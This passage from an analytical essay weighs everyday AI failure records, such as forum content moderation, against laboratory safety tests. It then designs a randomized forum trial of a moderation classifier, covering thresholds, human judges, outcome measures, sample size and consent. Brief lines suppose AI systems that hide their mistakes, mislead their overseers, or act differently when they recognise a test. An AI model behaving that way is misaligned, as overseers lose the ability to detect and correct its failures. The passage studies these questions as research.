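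Other work also starts from ordinary failures. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that many deployed AI products don't work, and that policymakers should deal with this before more elaborate ethical questions. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws lessons from 1,331 incidents involving children and links harms to mechanisms such as misuse or inadequate oversight, so that remedies can address the right stage.

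The opposing view is that a record of everyday failures is a biased sample, because it contains only failures that people noticed and were still able to write about. A system that hid its mistakes would be missing from it, just as unappealed removals are missing from a count of successful appeals. Fixing ordinary failures also might not prepare anyone for new ones. Marklund and colleagues, whose model ties catastrophe to extraordinary competence, would not expect a forum's word list to reveal much about that danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* itself predicted that the problems it described would become more important as capabilities advanced.

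Laboratory tests have the opposite weakness. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns against treating results from simulated or adversarial tests as direct estimates of how often a failure occurs in use. It calls for future work on whether its proposed measures help people detect, contest and recover from failures in real settings.

The disagreement depends largely on where people expect serious failures to come from. Moderation is good evidence if the failures come from companies that ignore harm to others, because some of the same companies now build language models and face similar incentives. If the failures come from systems that mislead their overseers, moderation is weak evidence of how such a system would behave, though it would still be relevant to whether anyone outside the company could warn others.

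### An experiment on a forum

A forum could test the first three premises directly. Suppose 60 communities use the same trained classifier for three months and volunteer for a trial. The classifier scores every post, and the researchers first check that its scores are calibrated.

The first time the classifier flags an account's post, a computer randomly chooses, with 20% probability, to log the decision and leave the post up. Otherwise the filter removes the post and notifies the author. Later posts from that account are handled as usual. Leaving some flagged posts up shows how readers and authors react when the filter does nothing, which a record of removals can't show.

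Two moderators and three ordinary users then judge each flagged post. The users come from groups that filters often affect, such as newcomers and people whose posts moderators have restored. The judges see the earlier conversation but not the score, the filter's decision or any later replies. They also judge a random sample of unflagged posts. For each post, they decide whether it breaks the written rule and whether the community should remove it. Their first answer shows where the software made an error, and their second can show that the rule is faulty.

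The communities use three different cost weights, with 20 communities assigned at random to each.

| Cost of a wrongful removal, relative to a missed violation | Threshold |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.09 |
| Equal | 0.50 |
| Four times | 0.80 |

In each group of 20 communities, the moderators of ten receive the judges' results every two weeks. The moderators of the other ten rely on complaints and user reports, as most forums do now.

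The researchers measure three outcomes:

- **Errors.** They estimate precision and the false positive rate, overall and for newcomers, along with the share of violations that the filter misses.
- **Detection time.** A fault is a word or type of post for which the judges consider most of at least 20 flagged examples legitimate. The clock starts at the first wrongful removal and stops when moderators change the filter. Researchers disclose any fault that is still there after 60 days.
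- **Retention.** They compare how many authors of legitimate flagged posts return within 60 days, depending on whether the filter removed the post.

Retention determines the size of the trial. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 35% in the share of authors who return, the trial needs about 930 legitimate posts left up and four times as many removed. If a third of flagged posts are legitimate, that requires about 14,000 flagged posts, of which the trial would leave up 2,800. The trial would also include 6,000 unflagged posts. If five judges each spend a minute on every post, the labelling would take nearly 1,700 hours.

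Several results would count against the argument from this small case to more capable systems. If moderators who hear only complaints fix faults as quickly as those who see the judges' results, the second premise is wrong for these forums. The third premise is wrong if appeals, reports and the other usual figures get clearly worse wherever wrongful removals increase. If the three thresholds remove nearly the same posts, the errors come from what the classifier measures, and neglected costs explain little. If wrongly silenced authors return as often as other authors, at least one of the supposed costs is small.

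A second trial could replace the classifier with a language model. If the model made fewer mistakes and moderators found the remaining ones just as quickly, the trial would provide no evidence that the problem persists as systems improve. Even the opposite result would not show how an agent behaves when it recognises that it is being tested.

The trial needs consent from more than the moderators. Each community should vote on joining and display a notice throughout, and members should be able to opt out of having their posts studied. Telling authors in advance which treatment they will get would spoil the comparison, but the researchers can tell them afterwards and restore any post that the judges found legitimate. Readers also take part, because they see posts that the filter would have removed. Of the 2,800 posts left up, about 1,870 would break a rule, or roughly one every three days in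 each community.

Some posts are too dangerous to leave up for research. The trial should exclude threats, sexual material involving children, private addresses, encouragement of self-harm, malicious links and attacks on a named member, even though its results won't cover those categories. Readers can still report a post, and moderators can remove it as usual. An independent monitor should be able to stop the trial in any community where harassment rises. The judges need pay, limits on their hours and the right to skip any post. These protections are particularly important for judges whom the researchers recruit because they belong to a group the abuse targets.
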